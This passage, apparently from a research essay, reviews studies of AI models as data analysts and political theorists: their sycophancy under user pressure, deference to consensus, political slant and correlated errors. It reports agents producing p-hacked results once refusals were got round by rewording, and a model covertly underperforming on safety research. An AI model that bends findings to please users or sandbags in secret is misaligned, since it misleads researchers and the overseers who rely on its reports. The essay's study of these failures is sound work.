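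In one confirmatory run, Claude Code decided after the analysis that the results counted as support because 16 of the 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. Agreement in direction is a much easier test to pass than significance. If immigration had no effect and the answers to the six survey questions were independent, the chance that at least five of the six estimates were negative would be 7/64, or 11%. Under the same assumptions, if each estimate had a 2.5% chance of being significantly negative, the chance that at least four were would be less than one in 100,000. People who want the government to provide jobs probably also want it to provide housing, so the estimates tend to lean the same way. Both chances are therefore higher in practice, which makes 16 out of 18 weaker evidence than it appears.

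*Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises the same difficulty for multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs many defensible versions of a study and reports them all. It may be unclear what to conclude from the whole set, and nuance is easily lost. An agent can now produce the set with almost no work from the researcher, so the conclusion depends more on whoever summarises the results.

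### Asking for a significant result

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether pressure in the prompt could change the estimates AI analysts produced. In 640 sessions, two coding agents analysed data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. The eight prompts paired each of two ways of framing the research with each of four levels of pressure.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and that the agents treated direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct and refused them. But some rewording got round the refusals, and the agents then searched systematically through different versions of the analysis. This inflated the results more when the research design left more choices open. A study of many countries over several decades, for example, gives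 an agent far more versions to search through than a simple comparison in a randomized experiment. The refusals are encouraging, but an agent may fail to recognise the same misconduct when a request describes it more respectably.

Balani and Panda gave a language model a fixed summary of statistical results and asked what it showed, so the model did no analysis and only its interpretation could change. They combined each of four sets of results with each of four instructions and collected 30 responses per combination, 480 in all. Another language model judged whether each response had reached the correct conclusion.

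When the results showed a genuine effect, the model never reached a wrong conclusion under a neutral instruction, but it did in 97% of responses when told to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses. It gave reasons to distrust the numbers, such as the sample size, rather than denying them. This is a harsh test, since a user who asks only for weaknesses should perhaps expect a one-sided answer. But it shows that an agent can be too willing to reject a finding, as well as to support one.

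Pressure from the user also doesn't always move the model's conclusion in the direction the user wants. One of the four summaries described a study too small to settle its question. When Balani and Panda told the model to search hard for signs of a meaningful effect, it usually didn't claim one. But the judge marked all 30 responses wrong because they presented the study as good evidence of no effect. The model resisted the pressure in only one of the four cases, where an apparent effect disappeared after controlling for response length. It reached the right conclusion about those results in all 120 responses, perhaps because the summary explicitly marked the effect as failing the check.

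### More accurate models, larger shifts

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) found that better models were worse at resisting pressure. They used simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. The data covered prices in six departments at 50 hospitals over five years, during which 18 of the hospitals merged. The mergers eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three departments. The final effect therefore averaged about 4.2% across the six departments. A standard analysis of the whole period gives about 2%, because the increases build up gradually.

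Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data under three prompts. In the neutral prompt, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they don't. Allen and Peterson also repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

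They measured accuracy by how close a model's neutral estimates came to the true effects. They measured compliance by how far its estimates fell when the user wanted to show no effect:

C = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

If a model estimates 2% under the neutral prompt and 0.5% under pressure, C is 0.75. A model whose estimate doesn't change under pressure has a C of zero. The most accurate models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to have the highest compliance. Newer models were generally more accurate and more compliant than older ones.

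Allen and Peterson suggest that the same abilities may produce both results. A more capable analyst can analyse the data in more ways, which gives it more ways to reach a desired answer. It may also be better at inferring what the user wants, and training on human approval could then reward it for giving the user that answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides ability, and 14 models from four companies are a small sample.

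The size of the shifts is also uncertain. If a model described the effect as absent, the classifier recorded its estimate as zero, even if the model had calculated 1.8%. Some of the apparent change in estimates may therefore be a change in whether the model said there was an effect, rather than in the number it calculated. The formula is also unstable for departments with no real effect, because an accurate model's neutral estimate is near zero there, and a fall from 0.1% to −0.1% gives a C of 2. But the overall pattern doesn't depend on the formula, because the frontier models' plain average estimates also fell sharply under pressure.

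It is harder to explain why a user's wish to show a particular result influenced these models when a stated belief barely influenced the agents in the immigration study. Those agents were newer, and they had to write a plan before analysing the data, which may have helped. A wish may also be closer to an instruction than a belief is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in conversation and found almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question. Neutral questions are a sensible precaution, though a researcher may find it hard to conceal a hypothesis from an agent that reads the whole project.

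### Nearly 5,000 AI analysts

Bertran and colleagues conducted the largest of these experiments, with 4,946 runs. They tested two Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether watching television news is linked to a closer match between people's ideology and policy views. Unlike the 73 human teams, the AI analysts working on a given question all had to estimate the same quantity, so they couldn't disagree merely because they had measured different things.

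Each analyst had one of five personas. One was neutral, one thought the hypothesis implausible and one thought it plausible. The fourth was told to look for supporting results within conventional practice, and the fifth was explicitly encouraged to search as a p-hacker would. Switching from the sceptical persona to the fifth raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the question. Switching from the sceptical persona to the one that thought the hypothesis plausible made only a modest difference. In the immigration study, too, an instruction to select supporting results mattered much more than a stated belief.

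The confirmation-seekers changed their methods as well as their verdicts. They more often removed outliers in the programming data, and in the television data they more often ignored the survey weights, which correct for how the survey sampled people. The sceptics used methods that made it harder for a result to reach significance. Any one of these choices might pass as reasonable in a paper, so the bias is easier to see across hundreds of analyses than in one.

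Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit every run, with access to the code and intermediate results. It rejected about 22% of the runs by the neutral, sceptical and sympathetic analysts, and 57% of those by the most determined confirmation-seekers. The audit evidently caught a lot of bad work, but the personas still differed among the runs that passed. The audit would also do little to stop a persistent user, who would need only about 2.3 attempts on average to get an analysis through if 43% pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models under test, and may have been less likely to reject runs with errors that it tends to make itself.

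### Why a missing answer key makes this worse

A model may attempt to prove a false theorem to please a user, but a proof checker will reject the proof regardless of what the user wants. Similarly, Allen and Peterson knew the true price increases in the hospital simulation, so they could tell that the models had moved away from the truth. With real hospitals, they would have seen only that different prompts gave different answers.

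The mail-voting study shows how easily a biased choice could pass unnoticed. Its estimate of the Democratic gain fell from 2.8 percentage points to 0.7 once the model controlled flexibly for county trends. An agent could report whichever estimate suited the user, and either would reproduce exactly. A reader would have to understand why the trends matter to see that 2.8 is the weaker estimate.

Choosing which result to report can produce a substantial error even if every analysis is defensible. Suppose different methods give independent estimates that are normally distributed around the true effect, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An analyst who runs 16 analyses, the human average in the immigration study, and reports the highest estimate will overstate the effect by about 1.8 points on average. With 53 analyses, Claude Code's average, the error is about 2.3 points. More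 than tripling the number of analyses adds only half a point, so the greater danger is probably that almost anyone can now run them.

A user could get a preferred conclusion without pressuring the AI, by running it several times and keeping the result they like. The newsletter *AI 160 What Passes for a Pause* describes an experiment in which 150 copies of Claude Code analysed the same economics data and reported widely varying results. Review by other AI models didn't solve the problem. Showing the agents the five highest-rated papers brought their estimates closer together, but agents that copy the same examples can agree and still be wrong.

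Training may also be worse at stopping AI analysts from bending their conclusions to suit the user when there is no answer key, because a reward model, unlike an answer checker, can give a higher score to a conclusion that people already believe.

The user's wishes may not be the only hidden influence on a model's work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

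### Don't human researchers do the same?

Human researchers also disagree about the same data, search for significant results and overstate what they find. On some measures, the agents in the immigration study did no worse than people. Under a neutral prompt, their verdicts were close to those of the human teams, and a stated belief moved their estimates less than the human teams' own beliefs seem to have moved theirs. Someone choosing between an agent and a researcher with strong views might reasonably prefer the agent.

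The confirmatory prompt told the AI agents to select results that supported the hypothesis. Nobody told the 73 human teams to do this, so comparing Claude Code's 90% with the teams' 11% would be unfair. A fair test would give human analysts the same instruction, and some would probably comply too. Codex's much smaller shift shows that AI agents don't inevitably comply on this scale.

Still, an agent removes some of the obstacles that a biased researcher normally faces. A co-author may object to a misleading conclusion because an error could damage their reputation. A research assistant may tell others what happened. Competing researchers have different prejudices, which gives them a reason to look for one another's mistakes. If researchers on both sides of a dispute use compliant agents, each side can get a competent-looking analysis that supports its existing view, without having to persuade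 a sceptical collaborator.

But compliance is easier to detect in an agent than in a person. Anyone with the data can rerun the same agent, with no memory of the earlier attempt, under neutral and opposing instructions and see whether the conclusion changes, which is impossible with a human analyst. Readers of a finished paper need the original prompt to check what the agent was asked to find, and Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their prompts along with their code and data.

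## Do AI models favour prevailing views?

Even when the user has no preference, an AI analyst may favour the prevailing view, meaning the position most common in a field, its journals or the model's training text. This isn't always a fault. A model that says universal voting by mail probably doesn't help the Democrats much, because several careful studies found no partisan effect, is using the consensus as evidence. If a researcher then supplies good new data that show a large Democratic gain, and the model repeats its answer without finding a flaw in them, it is deferring to the consensus. A model has a political slant if it would require stronger evidence for a Democratic gain than for an equally surprising Republican one.

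All three habits can produce the answer "no effect". To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the evidence or swap the parties and see whether the answer changes.

### Where each habit could come from

A model trained to continue text learns to predict what people usually write. On most questions that is the consensus, which is useful because experts are usually right more often than their critics. But the amount of text on a claim is a poor measure of the evidence for it. If 200 articles repeat one study's finding, the claim appears 200 times in the training data, although only one study supports it. A model can also acquire a slant if people on one side of a dispute write more of the text.

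Human raters can add to both problems by preferring answers that sound familiar or fit their own politics, and a reward model reduces everyone's preferences to a single score. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgments of each answer or pair of answers to open questions. Reward models and LLM judges matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. People disagree in this way about many questions in political theory.

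Graders trained on publication records may learn to mark down ideas that the field has rejected, even when the evidence for those ideas is strong. If referees find one side's conclusions easier to believe, the graders can learn to favour those conclusions too.

### When the expected answer and the evidence disagree

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and reports that a sceptical user didn't push them into treating settled science as an even debate. That is good behaviour, but a model that simply repeats the majority view would pass this test as well as one that weighs the evidence. Only cases where the evidence doesn't support the majority view can distinguish them.

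*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) constructs such cases from logic puzzles. In a small example, one report says that the activity of genes A and B moved in opposite directions, another says the same of B and C, and a third says the same of A and C. Each gene can only become more or less active, so the reports can't all be true, and the best answer is the one that fits the most reports. In the paper's puzzles, one answer fitted more of the reports, while another fitted fewer but was closer to what biologists would expect.

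When Zeevi and colleagues stated the puzzle's constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best-supported answer in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the researchers rewrote the same constraints as reports from different laboratories, Opus 5 often chose the biologically expected answer instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed less, and the change wasn't statistically significant.

Opus 5 may have had a good reason to defer. Two laboratories can get different results because they measured different things, and a scientist who doubts that their reports are comparable should rely more on background knowledge. But Opus 5's result shows that a model can solve the logical problem almost every time and still not apply the solution when it reads the findings in ordinary prose, as social scientists usually do.

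### Repeating researchers' own mistakes

A prevailing practice can also be a mistake. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, is below a threshold, usually 0.05. Many then treat results just below the threshold as real effects and results just above it as no effect, although the evidence is almost identical. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. The researchers put three questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asking each version of a question 100 times.

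In one question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model had to choose which drug was more likely to help a new patient. With no earlier studies to go on, the probability that A is better is roughly 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% when p = 0.049 and 97.45% when p = 0.051. Yet every version of ChatGPT tested was much more likely to choose drug A when p was 0.049 than when it was 0.051. "It cannot be determined" is a defensible answer on a strict reading of the question, but it is hard to justify giving that answer at 0.051 and not at 0.049.

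Another question had an indisputable answer. Patients in one group lived 8.2 months on average and those in the other 7.5, and the model had to identify the greater average, which doesn't depend on the p-value. Most models did fairly well when each option began with a reminder that it concerned only the people in the study. Without the reminder they did considerably worse, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 770 times that the groups were no different.

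McShane and colleagues expected the models to do better when given the American Statistical Association's principle that conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The warning didn't help and may have made the answers worse, perhaps because it drew more attention to thresholds. Several models did well when asked about prescribing a drug instead of predicting recovery, so reliance on thresholds was not equally strong in every case.

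The 12 models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer with a single letter, so they had no room to reason. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, still switched its answer at the 0.05 threshold on two of the questions. Current models may not do this, but they can still rely on the threshold in subtler ways. The decision rules that Claude Code wrote for the immigration study, for example, also counted how many estimates were significant. Developers can train models to avoid errors like the one about 8.2 and 7.5 months because those questions have an answer key, but there is no key for how much a new finding should surprise researchers.

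### Do AI papers do better on familiar topics?

Project APE, in which AI agents write policy studies and a model ranks them against published papers, gives a way to test whether agents work better in well-trodden areas. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, measured how crowded each paper's area was. An embedding model converted the abstracts of the APE papers, and of about 1.67 million economics papers published since 2000, into lists of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects have a similarity s close to 1. For each paper, Zampa took the 100 most similar abstracts and averaged

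exp((s − 1)/τ),

where τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At the main setting, τ = 0.1, an abstract with similarity 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one with similarity 0.7 for only 0.05. A paper therefore scores highly if it has many close neighbours.

Among 928 AI papers, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 45 more Elo points, a measure of success in the tournament (95% interval 7 to 83). On the usual Elo scale, a paper with a 45-point lead would win 56% of the time. With other values of τ, the estimate ranged from about 33 to 95 points. The effect is modest compared with the average gap of 480 points between human and AI papers.

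The agents may write better papers on familiar topics, where they have more examples to copy. Or the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, may be biased towards familiar papers, although it was instructed to reward questions that challenge conventional wisdom. Zampa favours the first explanation because the association was much smaller for the 41 human papers, at 10.8 points. But the interval for that estimate runs from −34 to 56, which includes the AI papers' 45. The difference between the two associations isn't statistically significant on Elo, though it is on the tournament's other, more cautious score. The human papers had all passed peer review at leading journals, so they may vary too little in quality for a pattern to show.

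Zampa suggests having people judge the papers, which would help to separate these explanations. A later check found severe errors in most of the AI papers, and the tournament judge often missed them, which makes human judging more important. Crowded topics may also have better public data and more established methods, which would help a human newcomer too. A paper on a crowded topic can also disagree with the prevailing view. Thousands of economists study the minimum wage, and a paper that contradicts most of them would still score as familiar.

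### Political slant

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic repeated the newspaper's test on two of the models, removing one feature at a time. The newspaper had told the models to write no more than 30 words, in language suited to a 14-year-old. It had also asked some questions on which most Republicans would reject the supposedly right-wing answer, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

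| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 80% | 43% |
| Repeated with the same instructions | similar | 38% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the style instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Most of the original result therefore came from the design of the test. But a model can present both sides and still favour one. The critic had other models grade the overall leaning of the answers in the last row. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% as solidly left. They rated 16% of Claude's answers as centre-left and none as further left.

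The critic suggests that some of this lean comes from deference to experts. On climate change, vaccines and tariffs, a model that accurately reports what specialists think will often sound liberal to Americans. Counting left-leaning answers can't distinguish this deference from a political slant. Such counts are also sensitive to wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models a political quiz under 300 combinations of language, instructions and answer format. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but their positions shifted considerably between combinations.

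A better test keeps the merits of a case the same and changes only who benefits. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent international disputes with different countries named, and found systematic differences in how the models analysed them. The two largest Qwen models in the paper rejected a scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22% and 14% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, since a premise can be plausible for one country and false for another. Researchers could easily run a similar test for social science by swapping the party labels in the mail-voting results and checking whether a model becomes more critical of the research design.

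Anthropic also gives models matched requests from left and right and scores whether they help both sides equally well. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic was grading its own product, with its own model as the main judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second judge, disagreed with the main judge most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them hadn't done what the user asked.

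AI models don't always lean left or favour the majority view. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The middle is also a prevailing view, and the best-supported position on an issue may lie elsewhere.

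Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo required two models to search the web and name one candidate in each of 479 American races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it was hardly following local opinion. These percentages exclude refusals. 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) reports that GPT refused in 313 of its 1,437 responses and Grok in 375. When Convovo turned off the search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused to choose on all three attempts in 441 of the 479 races. Its preference for Republicans may therefore have come largely from its searches, which often turned up conservative voter guides. An AI agent that reviews the literature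 before a study could pick up a bias from its sources in the same way.

People rarely force a chatbot to choose, and in ordinary use the effects look much smaller. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 users ask election questions in their own accounts. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When its memory of past conversations was turned on, its answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is closer to sycophancy than to a fixed slant. A slant in conversation also may not carry over into data analysis. In the immigration study, telling agents to hold strong political views barely changed their estimates.

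### Do different models give the same answers?

If one model favours a prevailing view, asking several others helps only if they make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models questions with no single right answer and compared the responses using a similarity measure like Zampa's. Different models' responses to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

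Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy. Any two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a description of a phone case. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20% to 32% of pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same question does not explain all of their similarity.

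In a new set of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% used a river as a metaphor for time. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and responses varied more when the prompt asked for variety. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and many might also have said "river".

Models also share errors, which matter more for research than shared metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on another set. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models answered wrongly, and on some of these every model chose the same one of nine wrong options. Mistakes in the answer key may account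 for a few of these errors, but they seem unlikely to explain a pattern this widespread.

Other evidence indicates that models can differ a great deal in how they approach a problem. GPT and Grok agreed in fewer than a tenth of Convovo's races. In the immigration study, Claude Code's methods were as varied as the human teams', though Codex's were more alike. It is harder to find out whether models also differ in what they overlook.

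### What ten judges are worth

Suppose n judges score the same papers, and each score equals the paper's true quality plus an error. All the errors have variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The error in the judges' average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the errors were independent, the average of m judges would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

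m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. With r = 0, ten judges are worth ten. With r = 0.6, they are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more barely helps, because however many judges join, the panel can never be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

An eleventh model whose errors were equally correlated with the others' would add the equivalent of only about 0.01 independent judges. A human expert whose errors were as large as one model's, but unrelated to the models' errors, would add one full judge if the final score gave the expert suitable weight. Human experts read the same journals that models train on, so their errors won't be completely independent, but even a partly independent expert would add more than another similar model.

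The value 0.6 is only an illustration. The 42% and 60% above are rates of agreement on wrong answers, which can't simply replace r in the formula. Measuring r also requires knowing the right answers. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether two judges agree often because both are right or because they share a prejudice. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same for every paper, which averaging can't remove.

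### Could a model be right against the majority?

A good test would need to mix challenges to a consensus that turned out to be right with ones that turned out to be wrong, so that a model couldn't do well by always siding with the majority or always opposing it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) used this two-sided approach to test ways of making models less conformist. It found that models that better resisted a wrong majority also became less willing to accept a right one.

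The "hot hand" in basketball would make a good test case. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found that players were no more likely to score after a run of hits than after a run of misses. For decades, textbooks used belief in the hot hand as an example of people seeing patterns in chance. The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later showed that the usual comparison is biased. Of the eight possible sequences of three coin tosses, six contain a toss that follows a head. The share of such tosses that are heads, calculated for each sequence and then averaged across the six, is 5/12 (about 42%), even though the coin is fair. A player who scores equally often after hits and misses may therefore be doing better than chance predicts. After correcting for this bias, Miller and Sanjurjo found signs of a hot hand in the original data.

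A current model's training data probably includes the correction, so the model's agreement would prove little. Researchers could use a model trained only on text from before the correction, or build an equivalent problem in an invented setting. They could also measure how much each new finding changes the model's confidence, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does for biology. If a finding lowers a model's confidence in a hypothesis from 90% to 80%, the odds fall from 9:1 to 4:1. The same proportional change in odds would lower 50% confidence to about 31%. By this measure, a model that starts out very confident in the consensus can still respond properly to evidence against it.

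Even a model that passed would often be wrong when it disagreed with a well-supported consensus, because most such challenges are wrong. Suppose five in 100 challenges are right, and the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It will accept four right challenges and nine or ten wrong ones, so only about 30% of those it accepts will be right. Readers so need a reason they can check for themselves. They can check the coin-toss argument by writing out the eight sequences, but they can't settle a challenge to how a field measures democracy that way.

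## Can AI produce sound political theory?

Political theorists rarely have data that someone else can reanalyse, so a reader who doubts their conclusions has to examine their reasoning. They mostly clarify concepts, interpret texts, test principles against cases and argue for normative claims. Some mistakes in this work are much easier to find than others.

### What counts as a mistake

To clarify a concept, a theorist proposes a definition and shows that it covers the right cases. The philosopher Philip Pettit, for example, defines domination as exposure to another's power to interfere arbitrarily in one's choices, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. A definition fails if it covers things that plainly don't belong, leaves out things that do, or just renames an existing idea. A model can search for earlier uses of a concept and flag places where an author's meaning shifts. Readers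 can check what it finds, but only they can decide whether a disputed case belongs.

The simplest mistake in interpreting a text is to misquote it, and a computer with the right edition can catch a misquotation at once. A model with the whole text can also look for passages that contradict an interpretation. But specialists who know every passage of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* still disagree about whether he cared more about the rights of individuals or the needs of the community.

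Theorists test a principle by working out what it implies in a particular case. For example, if everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, then people in many other countries should have a vote in American presidential elections. A careful reader or a machine can check whether this implication follows, but can't check in the same way whether it is a surprising truth or an absurdity that would count against the principle.

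An argument for a normative claim may contain an invalid step, a false factual premise or a normative premise that the reader rejects. Software can already help find invalid steps. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype, Pensatura, that states each argument's premises, explains how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalized. Lean can confirm that a conclusion about consent follows from premises about consent, but not that those premises are true.

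### Mounk's two-hour paper

In February 2026, Yascha Mounk, a political scientist trained in political theory, tested whether a model could write a competent paper in the field. Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated* contains the full paper and his account of the test.

Mounk asked Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking, to help him write a paper for a top journal. Claude consulted recent publications and proposed five ideas, and Mounk chose one. He then uploaded two recent articles from the journal *Political Theory* and asked for an outline that followed the field's conventions. Claude wrote the paper section by section, and Mounk gave one round of general feedback on each. For example, he thought too much of the section on Mill covered familiar arguments for free speech, and asked for quotations from more obscure texts, such as letters. The work took less than two hours,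 and Mounk spent longer reading than Claude spent writing.

The paper starts from recent work on whether companies hold power over workers and customers much as governments do over citizens. Claude argues that this work overlooks a more important kind of private power. Companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI influence what people come across, what seems plausible to them and which questions they think worth asking. Claude calls this "epistemic domination" and defines it as an actor's capacity to arbitrarily shape the conditions under which a political community forms its beliefs, preferences and judgments. Power is arbitrary if the actor isn't adequately accountable to the community. Like Pettit's slave owner, a company with this capacity dominates the community even if it never uses it.

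Claude traces the worry to Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in the nineteenth century about the pressure of mass opinion on individual thought. It argues that AI companies have taken this power furthest, because they can generate as well as select the material from which people form beliefs. Theories of democracy usually assume that citizens' views are in some sense their own. Claude concludes that these theories have left out a condition of self-government.

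Mounk was confident that a serious journal would publish the paper after minor revisions, though he admitted that it was "not exactly earth-shatteringly original" and that some references probably contained mistakes. He decided not to submit it under false pretences, so this assessment is based on his own reading.

### What a referee could have found

A computer could find several of the paper's faults. The first footnote is a placeholder for a citation "to be completed". Another cites a letter from Mill to Tocqueville and includes a warning to verify the wording, although according to the main text the letter "confirms" Claude's interpretation. The paper also presents "thinkable thought" as a quotation from Tocqueville without giving a page number.

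A commenter looked up two of the articles that Claude cited on epistemic domination and wrongly reported that neither existed. *The Time of Epistemic Domination* appeared in the journal *ReOrient* in 2022, a year later than Claude's footnote states. For the philosopher Keith Harris's *Epistemic Domination* (2022), Claude gave the wrong issue and pages, and called him "Kiefer Roberts Harris". A library catalogue search would have corrected both Claude and the commenter.

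Claude's account of Harris's argument is a more serious problem. The footnote describes his framework as "broadly feminist", but his paper mostly draws on mainstream work about evidence and testimony. Harris defines epistemic domination as one party's capacity to control the evidence available to another who has no similar control in return, and he stresses that the capacity need not be used. Claude's concept is very close to this and has the same name. Harris had also restated his concept for general readers in *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025), two months before Mounk's experiment.

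Claude's definition of epistemic domination does add something to Harris's, under which a good teacher has a limited degree of it over pupils. Under Claude's definition, a teacher who answers to professional norms and a school doesn't dominate pupils, because the teacher's power isn't arbitrary. A referee might accept this difference as a contribution, but would expect the paper to explain it.

Harris's article also suggests an objection that Claude doesn't answer, which is that one party's domination usually weakens as another gains control over the same people's evidence. Claude defines epistemic domination as something "an actor" can have, but its main examples are companies, some of which compete with each other. The paper lists competitive pressure among the constraints that stop such power from being arbitrary. If one search engine hid an important story, users might find it through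 a rival. Claude would have to show either that competition doesn't constrain these companies or that a group of rivals can dominate people together. It asserts that the parts of a broken-up company could "collectively" exercise the same domination, but doesn't explain how.

The historical argument has a related weakness. Claude says that Tocqueville and Mill theorized "precisely this form of power", but its definition requires an actor who can decide to use the power or hold it back. Tocqueville's account has no such actor because, as Claude explains, majority opinion narrows people's thinking without anyone intending it.

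Anyone with the paper can check these objections without an answer key. Mounk may still be right that a journal would accept the paper, since an author could probably fix the faults and people submit papers with similar ones.

### What publication would show

Some readers replied that Mounk had done more of the work than he recognised. He knew which journal to imitate, saw which of the five ideas was promising, and noticed that specialists would find the Mill section stale. A person without his training might have chosen a worse idea and kept the stale section. The experiment can't show how much his training mattered because nobody without it tried the same thing. In a better test, theorists and novices would use the same model, and specialists would grade the papers without knowing who had guided them.

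*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, has since published a paper written mostly by Claude. Svensson (2026) reports in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* that it appeared in July. But the philosopher Simon Goldstein provided the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student.

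This shows that Claude's writing can meet a leading journal's standards with expert help. It is weaker evidence that the article would have passed ordinary review, because the journal knew how Goldstein had produced it and its editor called the publication an experiment. The journal then decided to prohibit AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

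In *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) accepts Mounk's paper as a kind of existence proof, but he is more interested in what journals are for. The top journals in philosophy and political theory reject almost everything, which makes publication prestigious and therefore useful to universities in hiring and promotion. He argues that this slows the growth of knowledge and gives a few gatekeepers too much power, and he would welcome separating the awarding of prestige from the circulation of ideas.

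If he is right, whether a paper is publishable depends on the journals as much as on the paper. A journal that rejects nearly everything probably turns away many sound papers, and it may accept some papers partly because they follow its conventions. Claude had two of the journal's articles as models for those conventions.

Publication still helps readers decide what to read. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an expert's authorship is evidence that a view is worth considering, even if a model could have produced the same text. When a competent paper took months to write, readers could also infer that someone had thought the idea worth that time, but they can infer much less from a paper that takes two hours. Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) reports that AI-generated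 submissions have flooded some journals, so editors need a good filter more than before.

### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

Mounk's experiment tested many skills at once. Asghari and Biały's *Triangles, Justice, and AI* tested a narrower skill, applying a known theory to a new case. It used the theories of John Rawls and Robert Nozick, two of the most influential political philosophers of the twentieth century.

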